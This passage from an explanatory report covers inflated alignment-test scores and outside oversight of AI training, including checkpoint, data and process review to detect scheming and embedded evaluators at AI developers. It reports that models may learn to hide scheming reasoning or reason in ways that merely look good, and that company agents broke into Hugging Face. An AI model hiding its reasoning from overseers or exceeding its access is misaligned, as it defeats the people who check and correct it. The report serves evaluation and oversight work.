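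SIREN needs items that the search didn't use, because splitting a pool removes only the luck of choosing from the shortlist. Suppose a developer tests 100 equally good checkpoints on the 400 scenarios of the running example, shortlists the best five, and then applies SIREN to the same 400 scenarios. All five made the shortlist because they happened to score well on those scenarios, so their scores are about two points too high on average in either half. The score for a nearly equal weighting of the five would also be about two points too high, however many times the developer splits the pool.

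A developer that has already chosen its model and owns a fresh pool can more simply run that one model on the pool. This gives an uninflated score with a fifth of the computation needed to run a shortlist of five. SIREN is more useful for comparing two ways of searching, since a team that tries more candidates would otherwise seem to have the better method. It also has the great practical advantage of not requiring anyone to repeat the search. One alternative that Zhang and colleagues tried required 20 complete runs of the tuning software, which is feasible for prompts but not for training a large model. Neither method helps if the shortlisted models suit the test without behaving better elsewhere, or if the judge is too lenient.

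### Assessing the training run from outside

Disclosure depends on the developer's own account. In 2026, researchers who test models for scheming proposed *training-run assessments*, in which an independent organisation examines the training process as well as the finished model. Their main concern is that scheming may be easier to see during training than afterwards. A model just beginning to scheme will probably reason about it openly or get caught. Further training could then teach it which misbehaviour people notice, and developers may train away reasoning that looks incriminating. The researchers think this is more likely than not, though far from certain.

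The proposal describes three levels of access:

| Level | What outsiders would examine | What it could reveal about selection |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Intermediate checkpoints, including their unedited reasoning | Whether the released checkpoint differs from its neighbours, for instance in recognising tests |
| Data inspection | Fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning tasks, reward signals and graded replies | Whether the training material resembles the tests |
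| Process review | A log of each change to the training and of what prompted it | How often test results steered the training |

Process review bears most directly on inflation. Suppose a developer notices alarming passages in a model's reasoning and adds training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once is an ordinary repair, but after many rounds the effect is hard to distinguish from training the model to hide such reasoning. A log can record the number of rounds, which no test of the final model can reveal. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how many rounds are too many. Because the developer would write the log, outsiders would need some of the checkpoints or training data to verify it.

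Developers worry about leaks, and the right protection depends on what they need to keep secret. Training data and model reasoning are valuable to a competitor mainly in bulk, so assessors could work on the developer's computers with a limit on how much data can leave. An algorithmic trick can be described in a sentence, so only a non-disclosure agreement can protect it. The researchers suggest starting with an old training run, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The developer could also run the assessors' tests itself and return the transcripts. The work can proceed alongside training, so it needn't delay a release.

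Outsiders seldom get such access today. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to training data and internal evaluation results as highly limited, with access of any kind left to the developer's discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators have tested model checkpoints over the internet. It also describes an error that such testing would be unlikely to uncover, which Anthropic found and disclosed. The error made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, which may have taught the model to reason in ways that look good.

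### What rules and pledges require

No rule that Charnock and colleagues quote requires a developer to state how many candidates it compared, to hold a test back, or to report failed attempts at a gate. The rules concern outside evaluation and reporting more generally:

- **The European Union.** The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations.
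- **Illinois.** Under SB 315 (2026), large developers must publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law.
- **California.** Under SB 53 (2025), developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

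These rules could apply to selection indirectly. If an Illinois developer committed in its framework to keeping a held-out gate, its auditor might have grounds to ask whether it had done so. An external evaluator under the European code can test the released model on scenarios the developer has never seen. The resulting score is free of inflation, provided that no earlier findings on those scenarios guided the training.

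The voluntary pledges of September 2026 go further on access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting *embedded evaluators*, independent assessors who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised similar access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. An evaluator with that access could in principle read the records of which checkpoints the company tested and why it changed the training.

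The two assessments of this kind so far had other aims. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had planned to spend two days on site, and their AI-assisted analysis of the transcripts used about $400,000 worth of computing. They couldn't query the model involved.

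Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments examine a model's alignment continuously throughout its life, not only at release. They want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, with the developer allowed to remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. These reports could include the number of candidates compared on each alignment test and the number of attempts at each gate without revealing any training recipe.
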